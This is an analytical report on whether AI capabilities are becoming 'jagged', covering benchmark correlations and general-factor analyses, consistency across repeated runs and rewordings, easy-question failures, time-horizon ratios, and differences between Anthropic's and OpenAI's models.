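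GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so we can't calculate a rate of improvement or tell whether that ability is improving slowly or hasn't started to improve.

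## Are scores in different domains still correlated across models?

In data from as late as July 2026, models that beat their rivals on one benchmark usually beat them on others too. Krakauer argues that this correlation has weakened since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, but the evidence for this is weak. Rates of progress don't show whether the same models are good at two domains, because both domains can improve at the same speed even if different models lead in each.

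### How principal component analysis works

Suppose researchers test many models on three benchmarks and find these correlations:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Programming | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clock reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Principal component analysis starts by subtracting each benchmark's average from its scores and dividing by the standard deviation. Each benchmark then has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The method then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.61 each for mathematics and programming, and 0.50 for clock reading. The component's variance, or eigenvalue, is 2.21, which is 74% of the total.

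The second component, which has to be uncorrelated with the first, contrasts clock reading with the other two benchmarks and accounts for 20% of the variance. The third contrasts mathematics with programming and accounts for 7%.

When all the weights in the first component are positive, researchers often call it a general factor, because a model with a high value tends to score higher than the average model in every domain. But the calculation starts by subtracting each domain's average, which removes all information about how far apart the domains are. Models can therefore have very uneven profiles even when the general factor is strong.

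The size of the general factor also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of K tests has correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. When r is 0.5, the share is 62.5% for four tests and 52% for thirty.

Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it treats each score as a combination of shared abilities and an error specific to the test. Researchers often report a factor's share of only the shared variance, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those from principal components.

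### One factor or three?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on HELM, a large collection of language tasks, and found three factors, labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting how a text continues). Comprehension was the largest, accounting for 33% of the shared variance. It had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the factors were not independent. With so few models, the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science.

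A year later, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reported that one dominant factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac first tried to sort the tests into separate abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, but could not get an acceptable fit.

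One factor and three factors can both describe the same models, because three correlated factors imply a general factor behind them. The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that used a more permissive rule than Zhu's and kept eight.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers more recent benchmarks. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and its largest weights are all positive and similar in size. A much smaller second component separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. Half is less than the 66% Ilić and Gignac found, but this doesn't show a decline, because the tests and models were different. Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

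In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Its methods note gives these figures in the reverse order, apparently by mistake.) If domains were unrelated, the second figure would be close to zero. A model's rank on one mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on another only slightly better than it predicts its rank on a coding benchmark.

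Some pairs of benchmarks have few models in common, and the models' release dates affect those correlations. METR's time-horizon scores run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and the newer model would score higher on almost any test. Epoch notes that rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

### A general factor that rose and fell

Krakauer's study is the most direct attempt to find out whether the general factor has changed over time. Its models date from February 2019 to December 2025. Eight of its 14 benchmarks had enough scores in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82.

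Krakauer grouped the models into four periods and tracked the general factor across them using four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school arithmetic, MATH for competition problems and HumanEval for programming.

| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
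| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that until early 2024 developers all trained ever larger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Developers then began to specialise, in long reasoning or code, for example, and scores on different tests became less correlated.

The last row is weak evidence because it covers only four models. Krakauer checked most of his results by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation, and measuring the first component's share each time. With seven models and four benchmarks, chance alone produced a share of 64% or more about one time in 20. With four models this must happen far more often, and a rough calculation puts the average share for unrelated scores at about 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that he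 couldn't apply his check to this period.

He also sees a hint of a second factor in the last period, because the second eigenvalue is 1.88 and a common rule keeps any component with an eigenvalue above 1. But the eigenvalues of four benchmarks must add up to 4, and the first component's 64% share is 2.56, so the second eigenvalue can be at most 1.44. The 1.88 appears to be a third too large because the calculation divided by the number of models in one step and by one less in another. The corrected value is 1.41, which is below the 1.51 it had to exceed in the shuffled data for seven models to count as more than chance.

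The comparison between the second and third periods, where the figure fell from 92% to 80%, is more meaningful because the general factor is clearly stronger than chance in both. But there are too few models to tell whether the factor weakened. With eight models in the second period and seven in the third, a drop in the correlation between two tests from 0.90 to 0.73 is less than one standard error.

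Krakauer also added models one at a time in order of release and recalculated after each. On the same four benchmarks, the first component's share never drops below 90%. It peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. This isn't good evidence against a decline, because the old, weak models stay in the sample and keep the correlations high. But the 2.2-point drop from the peak is much smaller than a fall to 64%.

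Another of his measures is effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent dimensions the scores contain:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here the λs are the eigenvalues. If one component explains all the variance, d is 1; if five components are equally large, d is 5. Krakauer writes that on five benchmarks (the four above plus the science test GPQA Diamond) d rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. But his eigenvalues for all 19 models with complete scores are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, which give 1.23, a figure he also reports elsewhere in the paper. The first component explains 90% of the variance, which limits d to about 1.23 whatever the other components are, so d can't be 1.9. The higher figure may be left over from an earlier version of the data with fewer GPQA scores.

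### How correlations change without specialisation

Correlations between test scores fall automatically when the models in a sample become closer in general ability. Suppose each score is a model's general ability plus noise from luck and quirks of the test, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. If ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between two tests is 15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.90. If ability has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation is 0.50.

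With four such tests, the first component's share drops from 92.5% to 62.5%, almost the same as the drop in Krakauer's data from 92% to 64%, even though no model in this example has specialised. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Saturation makes it worse, because when all the leading models score about 95% on a test, most of the remaining difference between them is noise. Three of Krakauer's four benchmarks were nearing that point by 2025.

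Mixing old and new models has the opposite effect. Suppose three older models score 20, 30 and 40 on one test and 40, 30 and 20 on another, and three newer models score 70, 80 and 90 on the first and 90, 80 and 70 on the second. Within each generation the correlation is −1. Across all six models it is +0.81, because the newer ones score higher on both tests.

Release dates may explain some of the decline between Krakauer's second and third periods. He argues that they can't, because models barely improve within a few months, but the second period lasted 13 months and the third only about six. He estimates that MATH scores rose by 34 points a year. At that rate, progress alone could separate the first and last models by about 37 points in the second period and 17 in the third, and the wider spread would make the correlations look stronger in the second.

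He also removed the time trend directly, by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. On five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71. So models that score well for their release date on one of these benchmarks usually do so on the others too.

The 77% is probably the best single figure in the study for the strength of the general factor. It is well above the 40–60% that Krakauer gives as typical for tests of human intelligence, although people and AI models vary in different ways and take different tests. But it is an average over the whole sample, so it can't show a decline. Krakauer points out that it matches the share he gives for April to September 2024 on the same five benchmarks, and concludes that the field as a whole had reached that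 lower level of coherence. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the 2024 figure comes from seven models.

In all seven analyses that he checked by shuffling, the first component was larger than chance would produce. The second never was.

### What remains after removing the general factor

After subtracting a general factor from the scores, Krakauer finds that the benchmarks form two clusters. If the general factor explained everything, what is left would be random. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which require difficult reasoning, still have a correlation of 0.59. GSM8K and HumanEval, which he describes as tests of step-by-step execution, have a correlation of 0.53. Correlations between benchmarks in different clusters are negative, as low as −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

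Subtracting a general factor automatically produces most of the negative correlations that Krakauer reads as trade-offs, in which a model gets better at one thing by getting worse at another. Once we remove each model's overall level, a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests that contribute about equally to the general factor, the remaining correlations must average about −1/4, close to the −0.24 he reports.

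The results with the time trend removed are also evidence against a trade-off. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond are still the least correlated pair, but their correlation is +0.47. A model that is unusually good at school arithmetic for its release date also tends to be unusually good at graduate-level science.

The clusters are more believable, since the same pairs have the highest correlations (0.90 and 0.86) after removing the time trend. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) reaches a broadly similar result with a different method. It estimates a separate trait for each of many academic subjects and compares it with a general intelligence trait. Most subjects are close to the general trait, and the clearest exceptions are mathematics and physics, at both high-school and college level. If abilities are separating at all, quantitative reasoning is the most likely place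 to find it.

### Is the general factor just size?

Large models tend to do better than small ones at almost everything, so a general factor might reflect little more than size. Kearns tested this in a study of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. His dataset is much larger than Krakauer's, with 4,395 openly available models scored on 19 reasoning and language tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

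In a standard factor analysis, one general factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and bigger models scored higher on it. After Kearns adjusted the scores for model size, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but task scores remain moderately correlated among models of the same size.

Kearns then compared three ways of estimating abilities from benchmark scores. Ordinary factor analysis ignores model size. "Observational scaling laws" use principal components of past scores to predict performance on new tasks. His own hybrid lets model size influence several underlying abilities and allows for errors specific to each task. In the hybrid, the dominant factor splits into three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion created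 by model size.

His results don't quite support that conclusion. A factor model that leaves out size but converts the scores to a logit-like scale splits in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the split comes from the change of scale. Logits don't always have this effect, since in Zhu's data they make the first factor more dominant.

Kearns also tested how well the three methods predicted scores on a held-out task. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 1.16 for the hybrid. The difference between the last two is not statistically significant, but both did far better than size alone, so a model's scores on other tasks contain a lot of information that its size does not.

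### The general factor in 2026

Two newer studies use scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

Zhu analyzed scores as of 6 July 2026 for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The same model can appear more than once, with different amounts of reasoning. Four of the benchmarks represent paid professional work or tasks that require tools, so the set covers more than exam questions. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance. The professional tasks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance.

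Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimated drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Zhu points out that the adjustment removes real progress over time as well as any distortion.

These figures don't seem to continue a collapse that had reached 64% by 2025, but they don't rule out a smaller decline, because the models and tests differ from Krakauer's. To detect one, researchers would need scores on the same unsaturated tests for many models from each period, with a similar range of ability in each.

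### Correlations and widening gaps

Even a well-measured change in the general factor would not show whether gaps between domains are growing. Here are two possible successors to the same generation of three models:

| | Mathematics | Clock reading | Average gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 40, 50, 60 | 10, 20, 30 | 30 points | +1 |
| Successors, case A | 70, 80, 90 | 15, 25, 35 | 55 points | +1 |
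| Successors, case B | 70, 80, 90 | 80, 70, 60 | 10 points | −1 |

In case A the gap nearly doubles and the correlation stays perfect. In case B the gap almost closes, but the best model at mathematics is now the worst at reading clocks. If the decline Krakauer reports is real, models have come to differ from one another in more ways, though each could still have become less jagged.

Correlations are better evidence about how well one test result can predict another. Epoch's median correlation between categories is 0.68. If the relationship is roughly linear, predicting a model's score in one category from its score in another leaves an error 73% as large as guessing the average would. Within a category, the median correlation is 0.79 and the error is 61% as large. Combining many tests works better. In Zhu's data, an average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores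 on the professional tasks, and using three factors instead of one average raised that to 81%. None of these predictions extend to an ability that every model in the sample lacks.

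## Do models become more consistent within a single domain?

Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they answer more easy questions correctly and more often succeed again on tasks they have solved once. But there is little evidence that their consistency has improved more than you would expect from their higher accuracy alone.

A model can be inconsistent in three ways. It can fail easy questions while answering harder ones, change its answer when someone rewords the question, or get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. A single average score doesn't show which kind of inconsistency a model has.

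### A measure that accuracy doesn't determine

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions many times. One is always right on eight and always wrong on two. The other is right 80% of the time on every question. Both average 80%, but only the first gives predictable results. This measure separates them:

V = Var(pᵢ) / (p(1 − p))

Here pᵢ is the model's success rate on question i, and p is its average success rate. The denominator is the largest possible variance between questions at that average. For the first model, the numerator and denominator are both 0.16, so V is 1. The second model's success rate is the same on every question, so V is 0. At any average between 0% and 100%, accuracy alone doesn't raise or lower V.

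A high V means that a model repeats its results, including its failures. Running the second model five times and taking the majority verdict would raise its accuracy to about 94%, but wouldn't help the first model. The first model's two failures could also be on the easiest questions in the set, so interpreting V requires knowing how hard the failed questions are.

### Repeated runs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers ran each model five times on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing and handling files, and on simulated customer-service requests. They found that overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well models judge their own chances of success, improved only slightly over two years.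 It improved moderately on customer service and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Their measure for repeated runs, outcome consistency, is the average of (2pᵢ − 1)² across tasks. This equals 1 − 4p(1 − p)(1 − V), so it depends on accuracy as well as V, and a model that fails every run scores 1, the maximum. If V is 0, a model that averages 50% scores 0, one that averages 80% scores 0.36, and one that averages 99% scores 0.96.

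In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues used a statistic called intraclass correlation, which is almost identical to V when answers are either right or wrong. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question from GAIA and from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

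| | Accuracy, GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Intraclass correlation (close to V) | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, easiest level | 22.7% → 62.3% | 0.561 → 0.774 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
| GAIA, middle level | 23.2% → 54.2% | 0.662 → 0.745 | 0.76 → 0.75 |
| GAIA, hardest level | 6.6% → 44.2% | 0.304 → 0.629 | 0.83 → 0.63 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% → 77.3% | 0.735 → 0.496 | 0.75 → 0.65 |

On GAIA's hardest level, the two measures move in opposite directions. GPT-4o has high outcome consistency there mainly because it fails nearly every time. The small gains Rabanser and colleagues found on GAIA are therefore compatible with a real rise in V.

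V also depends somewhat on accuracy. When almost every question is far too hard, the few successes are mostly luck and V tends to be low. If question difficulties follow a bell curve and the model's run-to-run noise stays the same, going from 6.6% to 44.2% accuracy would by itself raise V from 0.30 to roughly 0.4. But the same calculation predicts almost no change in V on GAIA's easiest level, where it rose, or on FRAMES, where it fell, so higher accuracy doesn't explain either change.

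The fall on FRAMES is based on only 50 questions. The other models Mustahsan and colleagues tested on it all had values between 0.62 and 0.74, so GPT-5 is an outlier. They also counted any run that took more than two minutes as a failure, and a slow model might exceed that limit on some runs but not others. Still, GPT-5 was clearly more accurate than GPT-4o on all four sets of questions but more consistent on only three. The comparison includes no model from 2026.

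Repeated runs can also show how much of a model's error is random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides error into bias, a tendency toward a particular wrong answer, and variance, a tendency to switch between answers. In a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate as models grew. On a test scored right or wrong, variance's share of the error is p(1 − V), which rises with accuracy p even if V stays the same. A growing share therefore does not by itself show that a model has become less consistent.

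Models can also reach the same result by different routes. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports on agents that did 19 tasks ten times each. The sequence of tools they used was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, but details such as search queries and date formats varied more, at 0.69. This variation matters to anyone auditing the work, but it is weak evidence about whether the work was correct.

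### Easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) reported that larger language models still failed easy items.

The following year, the software company Salesforce released SIMPLE, a benchmark of 225 reasoning questions. One is the riddle about ferrying a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river, except that the boat can hold all three. The answer is one trip, but two leading reasoning models gave the usual solution of several crossings. According to Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise*, reasoning models raised the best score by about 30%, but models were still improving faster on hard tasks than on simple ones. Salesforce defined "easy" loosely, requiring only that at least 10% of high-school students could solve each question.

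The best-known easy question of 2026 is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, which most models got wrong in the Opper test. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon by a user who had asked four chatbots, all of which told them to walk.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports a more careful test of seven models, which were quite consistent across wordings. Six of them wrongly preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question, and they answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly across this and two similar scenarios. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving in all six phrasings and got 16 of 18 prompts right overall.

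The same experiment suggests that this happens because the stated distance outweighs the unstated need for the car, a pattern that *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls salience bias. As the distance increased, the models' preference for walking fell along nearly the same curve whether the destination was a car wash or a coffee shop. The need to bring the car should have made driving the answer at any distance, but it only shifted the curve toward driving by a roughly constant amount. Hiding the distance moved every model toward the right answer.

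### Changes in wording

Other instructions in the prompt can change whether a model answers correctly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one car-wash question, keeping the instruction to reason in a structured way and varying the rest of the prompt. With nothing else in the prompt, the model was right in 20 of 20 attempts, and in 100 of 100 in a second check. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt for a commercial product, the model was right in 6 of 20 attempts with one version and in none with another. A benchmark that used only one of these prompts could therefore report a score of 100%, 30% or 0%.

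Rabanser and colleagues tested rewording more broadly by giving each model five paraphrases of every task. Most leading models lost little accuracy in customer service, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The newest models generally showed modest improvements. Customer service may be less sensitive to rewording because the agent has only a few actions to choose from, whereas a slight misreading on GAIA can lead to an entirely different web search.

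They divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, which can miss changes on individual tasks. Suppose a model solves only tasks 1 to 5 out of ten with the original wording and only tasks 6 to 10 with the paraphrases. The ratio is a perfect 1, although every result has changed. The modest improvements therefore show that average accuracy holds up better under rewording, but not that models give the same answers.

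### The 50% and 80% time horizons

Time horizons offer another way to look at easy tasks, measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, and a larger ratio between them means that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Success falls from 80% to 50% over two doublings of task length when the ratio is 4, and over about 3.6 doublings when it is 12.

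Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and its successor has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Success on one-hour tasks has risen from 50% to 80%, but the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is still 4. The successor is more accurate at every task length, but its failures are no more concentrated in long tasks. A falling ratio would mean that failures had become more concentrated in long tasks, so task length would better predict where the model fails. A rising ratio would mean that the model could do longer tasks while still failing many short ones.

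METR's long-run trends for the 50% and 80% time horizons are very similar, which implies a fairly stable ratio between the two. Individual models vary more. The description of Manifold's prediction market *Ratio of Claude Mythos METR 50% to 80% time horizon* gives typical ratios of 3 to 5 for models from 2024 and nearly 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. For the first Claude Mythos model, traders put a 97% probability on a ratio between 5 and 7.5, which would be better than Opus 4.6's but worse than that of the typical model from 2024.

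These ratios are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon alone ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* pointed out that the model solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to 16. The commenter also suspected that a few failures on tasks shorter than a minute had lowered its 80% horizon. The ratios also can't separate repeatable failures from random ones, because an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length might mean that the model always solves the same eight tasks in ten or that it solves each one 80% of the time.

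### Why users meet more errors than expected

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains how an average can understate the errors users encounter. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, where long spans between pylons are less safe. If half the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8, the average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

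In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the correct answers at randomly scattered points, averaging λ per unit of length. Between those points, the correct answer varies unpredictably, and the AI estimates it by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. The expected squared error of this estimate is zero at a known point, largest in the middle of a gap, and X/6 on average across a gap of length X.

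The average gap has length 1/λ. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap, so the gap around it has an average length of 2/λ. Users therefore face an expected squared error of 1/(3λ), double the 1/(6λ) expected in a gap of average length.

Gans treats scaling as an increase in λ, which reduces errors everywhere but leaves the gaps just as uneven relative to their average. Doubling λ halves the expected error, but users still face twice the error that the average gap suggests. On the bridge, doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 meters, and people would still spend 80% of the crossing on the long ones.

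That conclusion depends on new knowledge arriving at random. If developers look for the longest gaps and fill them first, the unevenness shrinks. Adding a pylon only in the middle of each 8-meter span would leave spans of 2, 4 and 4 meters. The average span would be 3.3 meters, and the average span under a person at a random point would be 3.6 meters, a difference of 8% instead of 36%.

How a benchmark's designers chose its questions also affects whether users see more errors than the benchmark reports. The doubling applies to an evaluation that weights every gap equally. A random sample of the tasks people bring to models would give the error rate users see.

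A small experiment shows how much this choice can matter. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, the writer Aatish Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 randomly scrambled puzzles but failed one that was a single move from the solution. It also made moves on a puzzle already solved, and it assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

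Only about one random puzzle in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had seen almost no easy ones. A test of 3,000 random puzzles has about a one in 1,000 chance of including any, so it would almost never reveal a weakness that a child starting with easy puzzles would find immediately.

### Where uneven competence arises

Gaps in training data may not be the only cause of jagged competence. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on a task with two known layers. In each round, a network sees four weights, each placed in one of five slots. In the lower layer, it must add up the weights in each slot. In the upper layer, it must classify the first slot's total as low, middle or high, combine that category with an on/off setting carried over from earlier rounds, and predict the probability of each category in the next round.

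Tsiokos trained networks on the predictions alone and found that they learned the lower layer unevenly, in line with what the upper layer required. A simple classifier could read the first slot's total from a network's internal state in 97–98% of cases. For the other four totals, which the prediction never needs, the classifier's accuracy fell during training from 24–37% to 5–10%.

Their average prediction error was 0.0003 bits or less, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that ignores earlier rounds. Yet on sequences built to test memory, their worst predictions were further from the correct probabilities than that predictor's worst. In a later set of networks, 433 of 473 misclassifications were at or next to the cutoffs between categories, although only about 4% of possible inputs were there. Adding more of these inputs to the training data didn't reliably fix the problem.

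Further experiments held the training data fixed and changed one thing at a time. Three networks that had also learned to output the totals made 331, 725 and 637 misclassifications. Connecting that output to the part of the network that makes the predictions cut these to 117, 43 and 39. Networks given the exact totals as input made at most 2 misclassifications when each possible total had its own input unit, but up to 317 when the totals were entered as ordinary numbers.

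Networks could also lose useful knowledge with further training. Tsiokos took networks that computed the totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases and trained them for one more step on prediction alone. Afterwards, they were exact in only 393, 5 and 518 cases. When he kept the prediction training from changing the part of the network that computed the totals, all 1,555 stayed correct.

Tsiokos argues that gaps in coverage can't fully explain these differences, because the networks in each comparison had the same training data. The networks have only about 40,000 parameters, and he trained just three for each condition, so large language models may behave differently. The later networks' predictions were clearly wrong on 42 sequences. Of these failures, 20 involved misclassifying the current input and 3 involved the memory of earlier rounds, but Tsiokos couldn't identify the cause of the other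 19.

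## Are different developers' models specialising?

The leading developers' models have somewhat different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models have tended to do relatively well at software engineering, and OpenAI's at mathematics. But the differences are small, the newest models don't clearly follow this pattern, and there is little evidence that the differences are growing.

### Equal scores, different shapes

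The top models' overall scores are close. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra (about 62 points), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59).

The lead also changes often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. This count overstates the competition between companies, because developers often replace their own models at the top. In four of the seven changes that Epoch AI lists between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI replaced its own model.

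Models with close overall scores can still have very different profiles, as these invented ones show:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Model C | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Models A and B have the same average score but opposite strengths. The average scores of A and C are 20 points apart, but their profiles have the same shape. If developers are specialising, their models should increasingly differ in their relative strengths, as A and B do.

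### "Claudiness"

A hint of such a difference comes from the small second component in Epoch's benchmark data, which separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. These benchmarks have the largest weights in it:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | +0.35 |
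| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting what happens in simple physical scenes | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

A model has a high value on this component if, for its general level, it is good at agentic tasks (those that require many actions in a row) and bad at vision and hard mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the Epoch AI researcher who found it showed it to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values are all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest are all OpenAI's. The lowest five include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component isn't just another measure of general capability.

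Epoch compared this component with the components of random data of the same size, and it was barely large enough to count as more than chance. Epoch also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models. If only some Claude models had a score on a test, this method would tend to copy their results to the other Claude models and make the family look more uniform than it is.

Neither group of five contains a model newer than GPT-5, and hard mathematics is no longer a weakness of Claude's. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in June 2026, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10%, though possibly on the version of the test that Epoch later corrected.

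OpenAI has improved at the other end of the component. Its *GPT-6 Astra* claims the best results of any model in computer use and a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. If that is right, one model can excel at both ends.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

Epoch AI's domain-specific indices showed that, as of May 2026, Claude's relative strength in software engineering had lasted through most generations. Claude's relative weakness in mathematics seemed to be fading, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

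That September, Epoch's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported these scores:

| | General | Software engineering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | −2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | +3 |

Astra set a new record in mathematics with a score of 170, ahead of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was 2 points behind Astra overall but 3 points ahead in software engineering.

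Measurement error could explain the 3-point lead. If the software scores were as precise as Epoch's general scores (about 3 points either way) and their errors were independent, the 90% interval for Fable 5.1's lead would run from about −1 to 7 points, and the probability that it was really ahead would be about 88%.

The software scores are probably less precise than that. To calculate an interval, Epoch AI repeatedly draws at random from a model's benchmark results in the domain, allowing repeats, and re-estimates the model's capability each time. Suppose a model has only two results, one implying a capability of 160 and the other 170. A quarter of the draws contain only the first result and a quarter only the second, so the interval runs from about 160 to 170. With intervals that wide for both models, the probability that Fable 5.1 was ahead falls to about 76%. It could be higher if both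 models took the same tests, because an error in a test's estimated difficulty would then shift both scores in the same direction.

We can't say with confidence that Fable 5.1 was the better programmer, because other programming tests don't confirm its lead. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored the same as Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Astra led by 65.5% to 56.3% on FrontierSWE v2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

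### Do newer models keep the pattern?

Bogaart and colleagues give no separate mathematics and software engineering scores for Fable 5.2. The Hindustan Times article has results on individual benchmarks from November 2026:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
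| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |

The Claude score in the last row is for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards. Claude still leads in programming, which fits the older pattern, but it also leads in science.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. In Artificial Analysis' tests, it led Fable 5.2 in agentic scientific research, robotics and building 3D experiences. Fable 5.2 led in physics reasoning and factual knowledge, and on HLE-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This is nearly the reverse of "Claudiness", because Claude was ahead on hard questions and OpenAI was ahead on agentic work.

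Leads like these may not mean much, because a model's score can depend heavily on how someone runs the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench, nearly 28 points higher than its score in the table above. That difference is more than twice the gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

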